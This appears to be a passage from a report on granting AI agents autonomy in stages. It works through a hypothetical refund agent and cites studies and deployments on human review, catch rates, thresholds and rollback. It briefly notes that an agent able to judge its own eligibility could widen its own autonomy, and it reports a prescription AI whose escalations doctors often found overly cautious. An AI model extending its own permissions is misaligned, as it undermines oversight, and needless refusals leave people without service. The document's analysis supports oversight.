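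After an update to the model, the retailer runs the same cases on both versions. If the new version corrects 12 of the old errors and makes 12 new ones, its average accuracy is the same, but 24 customers would get a different decision. If the new errors all concern refunds above $100, the update has made the agent worse for the retailer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* recommends comparing versions task by task over repeated runs, which helps separate real changes from chance.

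## A first version that recommends and prepares the work

During the shadow run, clerks still do all the work themselves. In the prepare stage, the retailer starts using what the agent produces: the agent drafts each decision, and a clerk checks the draft and issues the payment. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

### What the clerk receives

For the cracked kettle, the agent's draft might look like this.

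| Part of the draft | Example | What the clerk can open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Delivered on 6 May, reported cracked on 9 May | The carrier's record and the customer's email |
| Rule | Refund damaged items reported within 30 days, with a photo | That line of the procedure |
| Decision | Refund $38 | The payment receipt |
| Doubts | The order page shows $83, not $38 | The order page |

The clerk then logs in to the payment service and enters the order number and amount. The agent has no payment credential, so a prompt injection or a misread rule can't cause a payment unless a clerk acts on the draft. The agent needs only the four safest of the twelve action classes: reading, calculating, drafting and recommending. In the approval stage, however, the agent has access to the payment service.

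The agent should state specific doubts, such as "no photo attached", which the clerk can verify in seconds. A score such as "85% confident" gives the clerk nothing to check, and most models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors in the airline tests described earlier.

The clerk also needs the original records, not just the agent's selection from them. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested people in a simulated air traffic control task. Software highlighted aircraft that might collide, and people relied on it too much. They were worse at noticing failures of the more advanced automation when the highlighting also failed. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary could miss an earlier refund in the same way, so the page should link to the customer's full refund history.

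### Edits and rejections as evidence

Each time a clerk changes or rejects a draft, the retailer learns something about the agent. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb used this kind of feedback. A language model drafted replies for 40 customer-support employees, who gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases. They chose between two drafts, recorded whether they had used one and why, rated the documents used to write it, and named any document that was missing. Human and AI reviewers then compared this feedback with the reply the employee had sent.

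Retraining the system on the feedback raised its score for correct responses from 0.851 to 0.882. Feedback collected outside live work had already raised it to 0.868, so live feedback accounted for a little under half of the gain. Live feedback also shortened the time between updates from three months to weeks. Employees identified missing documents more reliably during a case (76.5% agreement) than afterwards (63.9%).

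Airbnb's researchers also found that employees' preferences were an incomplete guide to quality. Training on the drafts employees preferred made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. Citations became more accurate again when the researchers kept only drafts that employees had both preferred and used.

A refund clerk could pick one of four reasons for each change: wrong data, wrong rule, missing fact or poor wording. The retailer can then correct the record behind a wrong price or clarify the procedure behind a wrong rule. It should count wording changes separately, because they are a poor measure of whether the agent decides refunds correctly.

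The share of drafts that clerks correct isn't the agent's error rate, because clerks miss some errors and change some drafts that were right. If q is the share they correct and f is the share of correct drafts they wrongly change, then

q = e × c + (1 − e) × f

With an error rate e of 5%, a catch rate c of 60% and a false-correction rate f of 2%, clerks correct 4.9% of drafts. About two in five of those corrections are mistakes, even though the total is close to the true error rate. If clerks tire and catch only 20% of errors, the correction rate q falls to 2.9%, and the agent seems to have improved although its error rate hasn't changed.

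The retailer can solve the formula for the error rate:

e = (q − f) ÷ (c − f)

Planted errors provide c, and a colleague's review of corrected drafts helps to estimate f.

### How seeing the draft first biases the evidence

A clerk who has read "refund $38" no longer judges the case independently. In the pathology experiment from *Stuck on Suggestions*, described earlier, experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. If a clerk would have offered $20 for a scratched lamp and the agent suggests $40, a final decision of $30 may look like a correction, even though the agent's suggestion raised the refund by $10.

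In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the review screen affects corrections. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also changed fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely differed.

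The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which figures counted. If the refund agent made ten typing errors and ten rule errors, clerks with those catch rates would correct about eight typing errors and three rule errors. Seeing mostly typing corrections, the retailer might then spend its time on typing errors even though rule errors were just as common.

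A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. The participants were online workers paid for a short task, so experienced clerks would probably do better on rules they use every day.

The retailer should therefore make rejecting a draft as easy as accepting it, by letting the clerk flag a problem with one click and add the details later. It can also hide the draft in a random 10% of cases until the clerk has recorded a decision. If that takes two extra minutes a case, it adds 80 minutes of work a day and produces 800 independent decisions in 20 working days. A colleague who doesn't know which decision is the agent's can settle disagreements between the clerk and the agent.

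### When review repays its cost

Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer L on average and reviewing a case costs r. Without review, the expected loss per case is e × L. With review, it is the cost of the review plus the errors that clerks miss, or r + e × (1 − c) × L. Review is therefore cheaper if

e × c × L > r

Human review breaks even when the agent's error rate is r ÷ (c × L), where r is the cost of one review, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L is the loss per error. A four-minute review by a clerk at $30 an hour costs $2. If the clerk catches 60% of errors and each error loses $80, the break-even error rate is 2 ÷ (0.6 × 80), or about 4.2%.

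| Situation | Catch rate | Loss per error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 60% | $80 | 4.2% |
| Expensive item that goes to the refund lead | 60% | $1,000 | 0.33% |
| Item under $20 | 60% | $20 | 17% |
| Ordinary refund, misapplied rule | 31% | $80 | 8.1% |
| Ordinary refund, reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $80 | 18% |

At an error rate of 5%, reviewing an ordinary refund costs $2 and prevents $2.40 of losses, which saves the retailer $160 a day. At 3%, it prevents only $1.44 of losses, so the retailer loses $224 a day by reviewing. Whether the clerks' reviews are worth paying for therefore depends on the error rate, which the retailer can learn only from a test.

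In the prepare stage the clerk also has to make the payment. If that takes another minute, r rises to $2.50 and the threshold to 5.2%. An agent with a 5% error rate is slightly below that threshold, so preventing losses alone doesn't quite cover the stage's cost.

Review can still be justified if the retailer is uncertain about the error rate. Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that the agent gets 20% of live requests wrong, and otherwise 1%. The expected error rate is then 5.75%, which makes review worth its cost at first, although the agent is probably good. Review also has a benefit that the formula leaves out, because clerks' corrections give the retailer evidence that helps it fix the agent and decide what to do next.

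The average loss, L, is also easy to underestimate, because rare errors can make up much of it. Suppose 4.8% of drafts would overpay by $45, and 0.2% would send money to the wrong customer, at a total cost of $1,000 each. If review catches 60% of each kind of error, it saves an average of $1.30 a case on overpayments and $1.20 on misdirected refunds, although misdirected refunds are 24 times rarer. A retailer that estimated L from ordinary overpayments would miss almost half the benefit of review.

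### What companies did in 2025

Many organisations that were using agents by 2025 kept people closely involved in the work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, though not everyone answered every question.

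Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The earlier finding that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation comes from only 31 respondents, who could choose several methods. Of those respondents, 52% used a language model as a judge. The main users were employees for 52% of systems and outside customers for 40%.

In the interviews, teams said they released agents to their own employees first because errors did less damage in-house and experts were nearby. In one company, agents suggested repairs to live computer systems and engineers carried them out. In another, the agent could read such systems and write bug reports but not change anything. Sixteen of the 20 teams had agents follow a largely fixed sequence of steps instead of planning the work freely.

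This caution suited the models of the time. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online retailer in late 2025, and even the best failed about 40% of them. When GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns", it overlooked a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived. Newer models are much more capable, so the ten-step limit that teams used in 2025 isn't a sensible target for 2026.

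The survey results also don't show that starting with human control works better. Pan and colleagues didn't compare cautious launches with bolder ones, and most participants came from the researchers' own networks or events. Teams whose agents had failed were unlikely to be among the 86. A person who intervenes after ten steps might be answering a question rather than carrying out every action.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

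Experiments test more directly whether a clerk and an agent do better together than alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

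The same researchers' 2024 analysis of 370 results, mostly about older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, but the 2026 analysis gives no sign that the problem is fading.

The benefit of combining a person with an AI depends heavily on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the 2024 data that combinations beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The 2024 analysis also found losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. A refund is a decision, so this evidence counts against having a clerk review an agent that is already more accurate than the clerk.

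Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If every error that clerks catch gets fixed, and every correct draft they change becomes wrong, they improve on the agent only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the agent gets 5% of drafts wrong and clerks catch 60% of those errors, their changes do more harm than good once they wrongly alter more than 3.2% of the correct drafts. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to 0.6%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil. This is another reason to have a colleague check corrections before they take effect.

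Results varied widely between experiments, and a refund desk may not resemble the typical experiment. The averages also don't show whether people prevent rare but expensive errors, which may matter more to the retailer than the average result. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. The finding fits the earlier suggestion to leave only photos and unusual stories to the clerks. The retailer can find out what works at its own desk by giving the same 200 past cases to clerks alone, the agent alone and clerks with the agent's drafts. Many trials don't test the agent alone, so any improvement over the clerks may be credited to teamwork even if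 the agent would have done as well by itself.

### When the automation fails

As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found this pattern.

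They then tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, software moved the aircraft apart itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students whose software moved the aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than the other students, but resolved about as many.

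This result only modestly supports keeping people involved in decisions. Twelve seconds matters when aircraft are converging but hardly matters for a refund. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Laboratory results from students may therefore not apply to people who know their job well.

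The research also suggests a more cautious version of the prepare stage. For difficult cases, the agent could gather the records and the relevant rule but leave the decision blank. When the agent drafts "refund $38", it has already chosen the action, even though a clerk carries it out. Leaving the decision blank saves less time, but the clerk has to reach a decision instead of confirming one.

### Arguments against starting low

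One objection to the prepare stage is that the person present may not check anything. Biro and colleagues tested this with doctors in 2025. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and that four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

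Making the clerk enter the payment doesn't prevent approval fatigue, because a clerk can copy $83 from a draft as thoughtlessly as they can click "approve". The prepare stage does limit how quickly a faulty agent can do damage, since payments can't go out faster than clerks can type them.

A more practical objection is that checking a draft can take as long as doing the work. Replies to patients are the best-studied case:

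- *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which added to the reading.
- TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at NYU measured a saving of about 20 seconds a reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out.
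- Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work.
- *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in live pilots, even though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

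Refund drafts should be easier to check, because they are mostly a few facts and an amount. Suppose a clerk needs seven minutes to handle a refund alone, and five to check a draft and pay. The agent then saves 13 hours of work a day. But if the clerk has to start again on more than about 29% of cases, handling refunds takes longer with the drafts than without them (5 + 7 × 0.29 ≈ 7). The retailer should measure the time with a stopwatch or system logs, because the clinicians' impressions were more favourable than the measurements.

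Customers also wait longer. An unattended agent could refund the kettle within a minute at ten in the evening, while a draft waits until morning. Most refund customers can probably accept that. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents said their users could wait minutes or longer for an agent's answer. Overnight waits still make the service worse, and the retailer should count complaints about delays among the drawbacks of review.

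The most serious objection comes from Hsu and colleagues, who argue, as described earlier, that a well-built unattended agent can be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback. They expect the unattended agent to include tested safeguards for halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, preserving important data and undoing changes. A retailer that relies on clerks might never build them.

This is a good argument against relying on a person as the only safeguard, but a weaker one for skipping the prepare stage, because the retailer can also apply a $200 cap and an hourly limit to payments made by clerks. The retailer can build and test these safeguards while clerks still issue the payments, and then learn about the agent's mistakes without giving it access to money.

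The prepare stage also leaves part of the agent untested. A clerk makes every payment, so the retailer doesn't find out whether the agent would send the right amount to the payment service, pay twice after a lost confirmation or stop when the service refuses a payment. Good drafts are evidence that the agent makes good decisions, but not that it can make payments safely, so the retailer has to test payments separately in its test environment.

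### Tasks that can skip this stage

The prepare stage suits actions that have serious consequences if wrong, are hard to undo, and leave enough time for a person to check them. It is unnecessary when errors are minor or the action is easy to undo, and impractical when the action must happen too quickly for a person to review.

| Task | Skip the prepare stage? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a parcel's location for a clerk | Yes | The agent only reads, so there is no action for a person to carry out |
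| Sorting requests into queues | Yes | Moving a request back costs about $1, less than a $2 review |
| Changing code in a sandbox | Yes | Automatic tests find many errors before the code reaches a live system |
| Blocking suspicious card payments | Yes | The decision has to happen within milliseconds |
| Paying refunds and emailing customers | No | The retailer can't easily take back money or a promise |
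| Preparing insurance approval requests | No | Errors may appear only later, as delays or financial losses |

For sorting requests, the break-even formula gives a threshold above 100% (2 ÷ (0.6 × 1) = 333%), so reviewing every request would cost more than it saved even if the agent were always wrong. Checking an occasional sample is enough for the retailer to notice an agent that bad and stop using it. Card payments, by contrast, need strict limits and thorough testing before launch, because nobody can step in while a payment is being made.

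A single agent can have tasks in both groups. On its first day, the refund agent can sort all 400 requests into queues without anyone checking each one, while clerks still make every payment.

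## When to give the agent more autonomy and when to take it back

Sorting requests and paying refunds carry different risks, so no single level of autonomy suits everything the refund agent does. The retailer has to choose a stage for each type of action. It should also decide in advance what evidence would move an action up a stage and what would move it back down. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

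### One type of action at a time

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, decided how much autonomy to give the agent on its own IT helpdesk by type of request. According to an IMDA case study, the company scored each type on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

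If the retailer cleared the agent as a whole based on a good average, it could overlook a type of case it had barely tested. Suppose the agent handles 300 requests without a serious error, and 15 of them are gift returns. The serious-error rate across all requests is then probably below 1%, but the 15 gift returns alone are consistent with a rate as high as 18% for that type of request.

Utah closed this gap by changing a rule in its pilot with Doctronic, a company testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Doctors review every renewal at first. Originally, the pilot could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own.

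The retailer can divide its refunds by amount and by how clear the case is.

| Step | Agent pays without approval | Agent pays after a clerk approves | A person pays, using the agent's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Clear damage claims under $20 (130 a day) | All others (270) |
| 2 | Clear claims under $20 (130) | Clear claims from $20 to $60 (150) | All others (120) |
| 3 | Clear claims up to $60 (280) | Other claims up to $200 (105) | Claims above $200 (15) |

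A claim is clear if exactly one order matches, the order page and the receipt agree, and nobody has refunded the item before. Ordinary software should check these conditions, because an agent that decided which claims were clear could extend its own autonomy. Step 1 also tests how the agent makes payments, which the prepare stage does not.

### Conditions for moving up a step

Before a type of refund becomes unattended, the retailer can require four things:

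- **Clean cases:** 500 refunds of that type in a row without a serious error, spread over at least 20 working days.
- **Catch rate:** clerks stop at least 60% of planted errors.
- **Rollback:** staff have cancelled a batch of queued refunds and switched that type of refund back to approval, both within ten minutes.
- **Spare review capacity:** enough trained clerks are available to review every case again if necessary.

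The catch rate matters here because clerks decide which cases count as clean. If they miss serious errors, the agent's record looks better than it is. To show that serious errors affect fewer than a share f of cases, when reviewers catch a share c of them, the retailer needs roughly

n = 3 ÷ (f × c)

clean cases in a row. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 cases if clerks catch everything and 500 if they catch 60%. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, it would be about 2,200.

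The retailer also needs a minimum trial period. At 130 small refunds a day, the agent would reach 500 in four working days and could easily miss a day when the carrier's data feed fails. If the feed fails on one day in 50, even a 20-day trial has only a 33% chance of including a failure, so the retailer should also simulate one in its test environment.

### From 26.7 hours of review to 9.9

At step 3, 280 of the 400 daily requests (70%) are unattended. If clerks check a random tenth of those during the two-hour hold, and all of the other 120, then

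review time = (120 + 28) × 4 minutes = 592 minutes ≈ 9.9 hours a day

Reviewing everything took 26.7 hours. The real saving will probably be smaller, because the easy cases have left the queue. If the remaining 120 cases take six minutes each, the total review time is 13.9 hours.

More wrong refunds will also go out. If the agent still gets 5% of cases wrong and clerks catch 60% of the errors they review, the number will rise from eight a day to about 16. The change can still be worthwhile because these refunds are small. Skipping 252 reviews a day saves $504, while those reviews would have prevented about $227 of losses at an average of $30 per error. The retailer should tell whoever is responsible for the losses to expect about 16 wrong refunds a day.

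Checking a 10% sample is a good way to estimate the error rate but a slow way to find a rare problem. Suppose one unattended refund a day goes to the wrong customer. If clerks recognise 60% of the errors in their sample, they have a 6% chance of catching each wrong refund (0.1 × 0.6) and would take 17 working days on average to find the first. Software should therefore compare the name and amount on every payment with the original records.

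Cutting staff as soon as review hours fall is the most tempting mistake. Two clerks have 12 productive hours a day, which covers 9.9 hours of review. But if a fault forced the retailer to return to full approval, they could review only 180 requests a day, leaving 220 unreviewed. Managers would have a strong reason to leave a faulty agent running. The retailer can give the other clerks different work and keep their approval training current, at least until the agent has worked reliably through a model update and a busy season.

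### What should lower autonomy

The Agent Reliability Profile from Hsu and colleagues limits each clearance with the validity period and floors described earlier. The refund agent's clearance might last a month, and a floor might be that the agent never pays the wrong customer.

The profile also has an invalidation list, which names the changes that end a clearance early. Hsu and colleagues would normally include a new area of use, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, and new ways for agents to delegate to each other. A change to the model or the software around it also counts if it could alter the behaviour the organisation tested. In their example, a vendor ships a new model version for a bank's payment agent. This type of change is on the list, so the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

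For the refund agent, the list might look like this.

| Trigger | Example | Immediate response | Condition for returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | A refund goes to the wrong customer | That type of refund needs approval again | A fix and a new run of clean cases |
| Drift (a gradual change in results) | Clerks find nine or more errors in a week's sample | The affected type needs approval again | A known cause and a normal error rate |
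| New model | The vendor replaces the model | All payments need approval | The old test cases, then a new run of clean cases |
| New tool | The agent can now issue vouchers | Block the tool | A separate test of vouchers and of the tools together |
| Wider credentials | Someone raises the $200 cap to $2,000 | Suspend the agent's account | The old cap and a check of recent payments |
| Lost control | The log or the hourly limit stops working | Stop all payments automatically | A repair and a successful test |

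Clerks sample 140 unattended refunds a week. With a 5% error rate and a 60% catch rate, they find about four errors in a normal week. If the drift alarm goes off at nine errors, it would give a false alarm in only about 3% of normal weeks. If the agent's error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in a little under half of weeks, so the retailer would typically notice within two or three weeks. A lower threshold would detect drift faster but raise more false alarms. The alarm also depends on the catch rate, so the retailer has to keep planting errors.

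Not every change justifies a full retest, and Hsu and colleagues list which ones do as an open research question. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk, with a light review for small edits to the agent's instructions and a full review for model updates or more autonomy. IMDA also includes changes outside the agent, such as new legal requirements. If the retailer extended its deadline for damage claims from 30 days to 45, an unchanged agent could start refusing valid requests.

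The retailer should be quicker to lower the agent's autonomy than to raise it. Returning the small refunds to full approval costs about $504 a day in clerks' time, while a faulty agent could pay out $20,000 before it reached the daily limit. Software can therefore lower autonomy automatically, but a named person should decide when to raise it again. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which clearance lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it. This protects the retailer even if nobody notices that something has changed.

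### How users of a coding agent grant autonomy

Users of coding agents usually decide for themselves how much autonomy to allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined these choices in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the difference as people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

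That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many of the agent's errors these users caught or missed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten, and Anthropic notes that they may be working on harder tasks.

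Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

### Could the models have handled more?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Each of its three pieces of evidence has another possible explanation.

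The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 (at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds). The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. These figures don't measure how much unused capability remained. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

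The employees' results could instead mean that autonomy kept pace with capability, since Claude would have needed less help if it had become better at difficult tasks. Claude also classified which sessions had succeeded, so the doubling depends on its own judgement.

In Anthropic's third comparison, the evaluation group METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need, not how long the model ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a retailer would need a much higher rate before leaving a refund agent unattended.

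The data therefore show that users allowed more autonomy as they gained experience, but not that the agents could safely have had more. Testing that would require randomly assigning agents different levels of autonomy on similar tasks and comparing the errors and harm. Agents could probably still handle some more autonomy than they are given, since a user who manually approves every harmless file edit is being more careful than necessary. But developers can run and test code before they release it, and Anthropic expects that autonomy may grow more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

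### Phased rollouts in Singapore and Utah

GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital public services, introduced the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech limited the first phase to its own employees and to lower-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking agents to tools).

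During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools, then had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. It also adds tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma. To reduce the number of approvals, GovTech also offered users a sandbox in which agents can run some commands without asking.

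This order is sensible because the controls came before the wider access that needed them. But the published account contains no error rates or threshold for starting the second phase. Agents are less established outside GovTech. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* reports that most public agencies in Singapore were experimenting with coding assistants, the second of five levels of AI engineering.

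Utah's prescription pilots have numerical thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must show more than 98% agreement with a doctor on its first 250 requests, which the doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives them. On the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards, agreement must exceed 99%. The state reduces review to monthly random samples only after the system passes both tests. The larger second test is necessary because an AI system can pass the first with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4%.

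The same office says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance. Doctronic's results show why the exact measure matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%.

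The second figure is biased in the system's favor. The second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so this review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A fair check would also give a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah set for Legion Health. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

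In the other 28% of cases, the system didn't recommend renewal. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations they reviewed overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but it would also change the behaviour the doctors had tested and could require a new test under the invalidation rules of Hsu and colleagues. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate monthly agreement rates for approvals and denials, so an increase in wrong approvals would be visible even if fewer needless denials kept the overall rate steady.

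After seven months, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt in March, and that in July Doctronic still expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that a doctor was reviewing every refill. That will no longer be true in the pilot's second phase, when Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases.

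### Deployments that moved back

Companies have little reason to publicise that they have reduced an agent's autonomy, so the known cases are probably a small and unusual selection. In one known case, Utah removed two medicines, butalbital and flecainide, from the list that Doctronic's system may renew. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives no reason for the change, but the removal shows that a regulator can withdraw permission for one type of action and leave the rest of a deployment running. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

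Anthropic restricted its agents more broadly when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as described earlier, but it did so only after the incidents. A retailer with an invalidation list would have made that decision before any incident, when nobody was under pressure to explain one.

### Reliability, habit or cost

Of these deployments, only the Utah pilots publicly tie more autonomy to a measured level of reliability. GovTech relied on security tests and new controls. Dayos considered how much harm a mistake could do and whether staff could undo it. This is a good basis for choosing where to start, but it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. IMDA also describes Stability Solutions, a software company whose employees check outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and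 more reliable, but the case study gives no threshold for doing so.

Habit and convenience probably played a large part in the increase in auto-approval among Claude Code users. Users could see whether the agent's work was good, so their growing trust had some basis, but Anthropic doesn't report that users measured error rates before switching. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users who had never wanted that setting.

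Convenience may also explain why, among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people had matched oversight to difficulty, the share would probably have been higher on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks. Claude estimated these shares and tended to mark human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

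The effect of cost pressure is harder to judge, because none of these sources measured it. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year, but that came from cancelling the licence for its old ticketing software and doesn't measure the quality of the agent's decisions. The refund desk would clearly face this pressure, since each day at step 3 saves almost 17 hours of review and the extra wrong refunds are spread thinly over many customers.

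The retailer can limit the influence of habit and cost by keeping a short record of every increase in autonomy, with the type of refund, the test results, the catch rate and the date the clearance expires. The refund lead, who is responsible for wrong refunds, should sign each record. A manager who is responsible only for staff costs can propose an increase but shouldn't be able to approve one.
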